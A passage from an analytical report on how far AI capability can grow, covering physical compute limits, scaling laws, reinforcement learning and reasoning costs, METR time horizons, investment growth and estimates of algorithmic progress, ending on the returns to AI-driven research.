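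*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the brain's computing and communication take about 3 watts, only 1.26 times a theoretical minimum of 2.37 watts. But at Landauer's limit, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10^20 bits a second. That is 8 million bits for each of 10^14 synaptic operations a second, while Cannell estimates that a synapse stores about 5 bits. The 2.37-watt estimate treats every detail of a neuron's changing voltage as information that the brain has to process. If most of that detail is irrelevant to thinking, a computer could do the same thinking with far less power.

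Even if Cannell is right about energy, it is a small part of the cost of computing. By his figures, holding a network the size of the human brain in memory takes about 1,000 GPUs from 2021. At 300 watts each, they draw 300 kilowatts, which costs $30 an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* puts the rent for a top GPU at over a dollar an hour, or more than $1,000 an hour for 1,000 of them. Electricity is then about 3% of the total. Its share would grow if chips became much cheaper, but a machine could waste a lot of energy before it became too expensive to run.

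A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubts that engineers must match the brain's efficiency before they match its abilities, since they could find algorithms as good as the brain's and run them on inefficient hardware. Cannell himself explicitly rejects the view that human ability is close to a ceiling. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could become vastly superhuman within days on the hardware it already has.

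### How much room is left?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that AI has room to gain about 24 orders of magnitude of effective compute in total, with about 13 from software, 6 from better chips and 5 from making more chips on Earth. They work at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, and call the paper a rough research note whose methods and conclusions they are less confident in.

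The software figure comes from comparing AI training with human learning. The estimate assumes that a human brain uses 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, and that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If GPT-6 were as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently, leaving five orders of magnitude to gain. The estimate then adds another 4 to 12 because human learning is itself far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their experience teaches them little, and evolution had to build their learning algorithms within the limits of biology. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

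The estimate for chips uses Landauer's limit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so the chip erases at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit allows 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so the best possible chip performs 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves a gap of a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues count this as 6 in their total.

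The estimate for chip production starts from AI's share of the world's electricity. Data centres use 1% to 1.5% of that electricity, and AI accounts for 10% to 20% of their use, so AI's share is 0.1% to 0.3%. This share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by about 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

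The software estimate is the easiest to test. The largest published estimate for an actual training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the human figure, not 100,000 times. Using it reduces the gap between machine and human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to about 2.7, and the midpoint for software from 13 to 10.7. The last column of the table combines this training estimate with the low end of the gains beyond the human brain, the current kind of chip and no growth in the world's electricity supply.

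| Source of room (orders of magnitude) | Davidson and colleagues | With a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run | With stricter assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, up to human learning efficiency | 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Software, beyond it | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | about 22 | about 11 |

The smaller gap of 2.7 still assumes that the system is about as capable as a person. The true gap is larger if the system is less capable, because current algorithms would then need more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the human level, and smaller if it is more capable.

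The figure for a human lifetime is just as uncertain. It corresponds to a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 32 years. Cannell puts it between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and at the upper end the gap between machine and human learning shrinks from 2.7 orders of magnitude to 0.7. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* describes four ways of estimating how much the brain computes and warns that none is robust, because neuroscientists don't know enough about how it processes information. Landauer's limit does give an upper bound, since a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. But according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan, this may be like using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

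The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond human learning come from a separate estimate by Davidson that he had not yet published. This is the weakest part of the sum. No law of physics gives a figure for how efficiently a machine could learn, so the estimate rests on judgement. The arguments behind it show that human learning could be better, but not by how much, and the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 million.

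On chips, Davidson and colleagues are closer to Cannell than their total suggests. They cite an estimate that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude, while Cannell expects one or two. The other four orders of magnitude in their total depend on technology that nobody has built. If a reliable switch wastes 1 eV, as Cannell thinks, the gap falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 4.8. The calculation also omits the energy used to fetch numbers from memory, which on current hardware is far more than the arithmetic uses.

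Increasing energy use 3,000-fold is physically possible but hard to imagine in practice. The world economy uses about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight that hits the planet.

Even the stricter total of 11 orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 billion. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, it would take 11 years to grow by 11 orders of magnitude and 24 years to grow by 24. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop AI near the human level, although they could end the current rate of growth within a generation. Davidson and colleagues deliberately left out regulation, money and the growing difficulty of research, any of which could slow progress much sooner. They estimated what is feasible and did not price any of the steps.

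Some problems take twice as much work to solve exactly each time an element is added. For these problems, 24 more orders of magnitude of effective compute would let a machine handle only about 80 more elements. Genewein and colleagues count this kind of limit among those that no superintelligence could escape, but they note that it often describes the worst case and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing.

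## How much capability does more computing power buy?

Physics allows far more computing power, but that matters only if it makes systems more capable. The best evidence on this comes from large language models, because researchers have trained them at many sizes and recorded how well each one performed.

A language model learns by predicting text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its **loss** on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a long text. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, while one that gives it a 5% chance has a loss of 3. Better predictors have a lower average loss, but even the best possible one couldn't reach zero, because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next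 one.

### From compute to loss

A **scaling law** is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The details of a network's shape hardly mattered. With the best choice of model size, the loss *L* depended on compute *C* as

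*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute cuts this loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

This formula would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked, which Kaplan and colleagues knew couldn't happen. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) added a floor and separated the effects of model size and data:

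*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens *D* grows. A small model can't represent everything in a huge dataset, and a huge model learns little from a small dataset, so the most efficient way to reduce the loss is to increase both together. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. The 2022 study tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%.

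The constants in the original fit were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With their constants, we can calculate what a hundred times more compute would have done for Chinchilla.

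| | Chinchilla | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss no model can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The total loss falls by only 4%, but the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

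So the exponent of 0.05, and the factor of a million that follows from it, shouldn't be applied to the reducible loss. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains why the two studies reported such different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model, and they fitted a curve with no floor. For the reducible loss, the exponent is 0.155 with the original 2022 constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. Returns still diminish, but halving the reducible loss takes between about 50 and 90 times the compute, rather than a million times.

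These curves have predicted some large models well. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the 2022 formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated to larger training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits whose slopes vary between settings. No known principle guarantees that a curve will hold if compute grows another thousandfold.

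### Ord's scaling paradox

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the curves are less impressive than people usually assume. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that their logarithmic axes make a steep rise in required compute look like a straight line. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent implies that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the computation it requires grows faster than about the third power.

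GPT-3 was noticeably better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used roughly 70 times the compute of the one before. Ord remarks that in most fields we would expect to notice a difference after using 70 times the resources. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given result, but he argues that they don't change how steeply the requirement rises from one step to the next. If each step took ten times the compute of the last, it still does when every step needs only a third as much compute as before.

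Scaling has nevertheless worked very well. Ord argues that this is because AI spending started so low that companies could increase it thousands of times over and still afford it. They also hoped for enormous benefits, perhaps including systems able to replace much of human labour. He sees the scaling laws as evidence of poor but predictable returns.

He is right about the direction, but his 20th power depends on measuring ability as one divided by the total loss, which isn't a natural measure. A floor in the loss would by itself produce the bend in the 2022 study's chart, which he reads as a sign of even worse scaling. As the total loss approaches the floor, *E*, the line must flatten even if the reducible loss keeps falling at the same rate.

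A percentage fall in loss also doesn't measure how much better a model has become. In the table, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.088 per token, or 4%. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, this means the larger model gives the correct text a probability about 10^38 times higher. Both figures describe the same improvement, and neither is a good measure of intelligence. We have to look at what the models can do to learn whether the improvement matters.

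### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Companies now use compute for more than training models to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies can also let a trained model write out more reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute each time the model runs.

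More reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning both improve a model's performance, though at different rates. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, letting o1 reason for a hundred times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using a hundred times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute.

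RL was still cheap to increase at first, because companies had been spending so little on it. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as the earlier text-prediction stage. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute from 1.01 units to 1.1, or about 9%. But once the two stages use the same amount, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They couldn't repeat that increase for so little extra money. He guesses that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take another millionfold increase in RL. For Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five whole data centres.

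That guess comes from multiplying several rough ratios, and Ord had RL curves from only one company and one kind of test. A larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows. Its longest run stayed close to the curve the researchers had extrapolated from the earlier part of training, so RL performance can be predictable too.

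An S-shaped curve has a ceiling. Scores on a fixed set of problems can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten even if the model keeps improving at harder problems. A curve that flattens at 60% is a worse sign, because it suggests that this way of training has stopped working on the problems that remain unsolved. The study found that the height of the ceiling depends on the training method and that larger models have higher ceilings.

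A company pays for training once but pays for reasoning with every answer, so an answer that takes 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to produce. Ord adds that longer reasoning gives a model more time rather than more intelligence. That distinction matters less if the extra time lets the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, since this report is about performance and its price.

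### Why a small fall in error can matter

Many useful tasks require a long series of steps. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. The chance drops to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If any error ruins a task and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the same chance holds for a task of about 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. Each tenfold fall in the error rate allows tasks about ten times as long.

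Ord has applied the same idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, but he measures a task by how long it takes a person instead of by its number of steps. *Agent Economics* illustrates his model with an agent that has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its chance falls to 25% for a two-hour task and about 6% for a four-hour one. The agent would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

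Real tasks differ from this model. Agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, for example by running a program to see whether it works. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the task length at which it has even odds of success rises from 69 steps to 693. But an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step, so failures aren't independent.

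Difficulty also varies between tasks of the same length. An agent may fail some almost at once and find nothing hard in others. Agents still working after an hour are therefore more likely to have an easy task, so their risk of failing in the next minute should fall as they work. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found such a decline. He notes that Hamilton's estimates of the task length at which agents reach 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20 from those of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The data provide little evidence about very high reliability, which a hospital or a bank would need.

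### What the models can do

METR tries to measure this kind of progress directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates an agent's 50% **time horizon**, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

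METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent results by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current test has too few tasks that long, so we don't know how far beyond 16 hours the best systems now reach.

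Agents' time horizons grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in about three years. That is an increase of more than 270 times, or one doubling every four to five months. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate, it grew about a thousandfold in the same period, so time horizons grew almost as fast. Loss would have been a poor guide to this growth. By the corrected formula, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by a factor of about 3.4. If errors per step had fallen by the same factor, time horizons would have grown only 3.4-fold.

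Companies also trained models specifically to work as agents and let them reason for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute on a single kind of training. METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable results, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about five hours and a 99% chance of completing one of about 14 minutes.

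Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so we can compare models that took different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for OpenAI's latest flagship, so the rise has continued at about the same rate.

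If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase now goes with a gain of about 15 points on the index, which looks like the diminishing returns that Ord describes. But the time horizons of largely the same models grew almost in proportion to compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled about six times, or once for every four points. Neither scale is a truer measure of intelligence than the other, but the time horizon better reflects what the capability is worth to an employer who wants to hand over longer pieces of work.

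### What does the work cost?

METR aims to find the best performance a model can reach, so it lets agents use a lot of compute. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord uses a 2025 METR chart to estimate how much this costs. He divides the agent's cost for a task by the time a person would take to do it, then compares this hourly cost with that of a human software engineer, about $120.

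At their cheapest, the agents cost far less than people. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour and Grok 4 about 40 cents. But hourly costs rose quickly as tasks approached the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times as much as a 45-minute task, which cost about $10. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest that o3 could complete half the time, it cost $350 an hour.

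Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as time horizons lengthen, though he acknowledges that it is weak in places. The chart covers only a few models, all now well behind the frontier, and METR estimated some of OpenAI's prices, perhaps too high. The costs also date from when METR tested each model, and the price of a given capability tends to fall afterwards. METR's trend shows when models can first reach a given time horizon. If Ord is right, long time horizons will become affordable some time after that.

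Companies may still profit if a task's value rises faster than its length. One person who can finish a year-long project, for example, may be worth more than twelve people who can each do only month-long ones. OpenAI has published a chart in which its computing power and revenue both roughly tripled each year. It argues that investment in compute brings in the revenue that pays for the next investment, but the chart can't show whether compute drove revenue or the reverse. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford, and he doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

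### How long can the spending grow?

Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, so most of that growth came from spending more. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, which is 77% more than the previous year.

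Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. If the $725 billion grew by 77% every year, it would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, in less than nine years. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the average rate that Genewein and colleagues give for investment in computing hardware, it would pass that level in five to six years.

A calculation based on electricity gives a similar answer. Davidson and colleagues, cited in the previous section, estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. If compute per unit of energy improves as fast as compute per dollar, power use will rise in step with spending. If both grow 2.5-fold a year, AI would need about 10% to 30% of today's supply after five years. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, so shortages could slow growth well before then.

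Text may run short too. The 2022 study projects that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion needs about 216 trillion. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires about ten times as much text. Ord expects companies to put a smaller share of their compute into text prediction as good text runs out. Genewein and colleagues think that models could learn instead from data they generate by acting in simulations or in the real world. This would require more compute and tasks that give reliable feedback.

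By the definition at the start of this report, gains in capability are cheap only if each further gain costs no more than the last. Recent progress has not been cheap as measured by the Capabilities Index, because companies have spent much more each year to gain about the same number of points. Training has met the definition so far when progress is measured by time horizon. Horizons have grown about sixfold a year or more while investment has grown about 2.5-fold, so each additional hour has taken less investment than the last. The cost of running the agents may cancel some of that advantage.

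Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year if they kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give. If the recent relationship between effective compute and the index held, the index would rise nine or ten points a year instead of 15. The gain might be smaller, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

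Ord expects compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half. He acknowledges that companies may find new ways to use compute, so that a series of S-shaped curves adds up to a long rise, as happened with computer chips. In February 2026, he predicted little slowing that year and an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The index's steady rise through September 2026 is consistent with both his prediction and a forecast of no slowdown.

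## How far do better algorithms lower the price?

If companies can't keep raising their spending on computers so quickly, AI progress will depend more on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Companies rarely train a new model just to match an old one, so researchers usually infer the gains from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they knew its size, the amount of text it had trained on, its publication date and how well it predicted standard test passages. They took the 2022 scaling law, with its *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, and let every parameter and token count for more each year:

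*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N* · e^(*aY*))^α + *B*/(*D* · e^(*bY*))^β

Here *Y* is the number of years since a base year, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which better methods increase a model's effective parameters and data. Their preferred version omits *E*, which they couldn't estimate precisely from the data. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to 3. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Growth in compute still improved the models more than better algorithms did.

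### Why the estimates disagree

Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists a 2025 estimate of 6-fold improvement a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Anson Ho, who wrote the article and worked on both studies, now guesses 10-fold a year for all stages of training, probably between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says his answer might vary from day to day.

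The 2024 study covers only the stage in which models learn to predict text, while later ones use benchmark scores and capture some of the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so efficiency can seem to rise faster than it does on untested work.

Data is also scarce, because companies often keep their training compute secret. One way to estimate efficiency gains is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With only a few models, the line can imply an absurd rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. More elaborate statistical models avoid such results, but they may assume that all companies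 have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false.

A comparison of two models gives a more believable figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a wide-ranging multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies algorithms became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year. The evidence doesn't support a figure more exact than "several times a year".

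### Following is cheaper than leading

The highest estimates are for catching up with a capability level that some developer has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed to catch up fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

Followers can save so much partly because they can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also does little for a company that wants to go beyond the best existing model, since it has no better model to imitate.

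On the other hand, measuring how much less compute it takes to match an old result may capture only a small part of what better algorithms achieve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 engineers could match AlexNet, the image-recognition program from 2012, with a 44th of the compute. This is a gain of 1.7 times a year, well below the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues give for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown warn that such comparisons cover only things that machines can already do. Existing methods might need an astronomical amount of compute to produce a new ability, and the comparisons leave out the work that first makes it feasible.

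The price of using AI also depends on whether we want last year's performance or this year's best. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach of MIT and others, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18. At those rates, if running today's best model on a benchmark costs $1,000, matching its score next year should cost $100 to $200, while running next year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

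Better algorithms account for only part of the fall in price. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the same paper's estimate that they lower the price by a factor of about 3 a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, the two together lower the price by a factor of 4.5, and competition and more efficient ways of serving customers would have to account for the rest.

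Even without that extra help, imitation soon becomes very cheap. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the compute cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So any level of ability that one company reaches at great expense could become widely affordable within a decade, even if reaching the next level is always expensive.

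### Do the savings need a bigger computer?

Ho and colleagues' rate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by training small models with and without them.

Most of the inventions improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying their separate effects gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. But a model that combined them all was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, because the improvements overlapped. Adding rough published estimates for better data and other changes raised the total gain to about 76 times, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

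Gundlach and colleagues think that scale explains most of the difference. The transformer, the design that replaced LSTMs after 2017, has a larger advantage in larger models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to a large 2023 training run, they estimate that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better ratio of data to model size, as described in the Chinchilla paper, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements they counted cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes cut compute by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year.

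That is closer to 22,000 but still 6.5 times too small, and it depends on a very large extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trend for LSTMs extends to about 100,000 times the compute that any of them used. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers. But if the result is even roughly right, it contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who credit most of the progress to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

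It also makes the yearly rate hard to interpret. If nobody improved the transformer again, companies that kept training larger ones would still seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM of the same size, though they would gain nothing over the transformers that everybody already uses. A company can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once, so part of the measured progress comes from spending more on an old invention.

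The apparent gain depends on spending. The 63% figure corresponds to compute that grows 4.1 times a year. If a company's budget stopped growing, its compute would rise only as fast as hardware improved, 1.5 times a year, and the same relationship would give a gain of about 15%. Small laboratories have always been in roughly this position, and in the smallest experiments algorithms improved more slowly than hardware.

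Better data is a rival explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that companies have gained mostly by improving their training data, though he thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training each year's published model design on each year's public collection of text, from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is far less than the 44 times we get by multiplying the two separate gains.

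Those experiments were also small, and data quality may matter less for large models. A small model needs carefully chosen text because it can't hold much, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han add that new designs may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show.

In favour of the data explanation, Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. This suggests companies can make progress without bigger training runs, but good data costs money too. One data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion last year. Filtering the existing internet more carefully will eventually stop producing gains, so companies will need to pay for new material or have models generate it.

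### What the growth in effective compute depends on

Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute uses factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Only the investment factor would disappear if companies stopped increasing their hardware budgets. The table shows what would remain under different estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute with rising investment | With a fixed hardware budget |
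|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | 11.25 | 4.5 |
| 6 (the 2025 estimate) | 22.5 | 9 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's guess) | 37.5 | 15 |

With a fixed budget, a tenfold increase would take two years at the lowest estimated rate of progress and about ten months at the highest. Even the lowest rate would be fast in most industries.

The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. If some of their gains appear only in larger training runs, a fixed budget would reduce those gains. Companies must also pay for the research that produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold each year. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its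 research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Nobody knows how much of the threefold gain would remain if companies stopped expanding their research.

### Learning from less

People learn from far less text than language models do, so much better ways of learning exist, at least by that measure. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day will have met about 220 million by the age of 20. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, about 5,000 times as many. Models also need many examples of practical work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses the objection that today's algorithms would need millions of step-by-step records of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress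 but probably wouldn't prevent one.

The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage over models, because Chinchilla learned far more facts than any person knows, and children also learn from what they see and touch. Evolution gave us a head start as well, but the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to store the several terabytes of text Chinchilla was trained on. We must therefore inherit mostly a good way of learning, and engineers could in principle find one too.

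An algorithm that learns from less data won't necessarily need less compute. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the 10^24 that Davidson and colleagues assume for a human lifetime of learning. By that estimate, the brain does thousands of times more computation than Chinchilla did for each word it learns from, although much of that is for seeing and moving. Perhaps people learn more from each sentence because their brains do more computation on it. An algorithm that did the same would help a company short of data, but it might not make training cheaper.

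The gap between people and models is therefore good evidence that better learning is feasible, but weak evidence that it is cheap. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, one author discusses what might hold back current methods. He finds most of the proposed limits unconvincing but considers data efficiency one of the two most plausible, and is unsure how much progress researchers have made on it.

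### Does research keep paying when AI does it?

The easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one may take more research than the last. Economists summarise this with a **returns parameter**, *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *A* is efficiency and *S* is all the research done so far, in suitable units, then

*A* = *S*^*r*

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* about 1. If that is right, effort has grown so quickly that all past research adds up to about 11 months of work at today's rate. If companies then stopped expanding their research, another year of work would multiply the total by 2.1, the next by 1.5 and the one after by 1.3, and efficiency would grow by the same factors. Progress would then slow sharply within three years, unless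 something other than extra people and money increased research effort.

AI might do that. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
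| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

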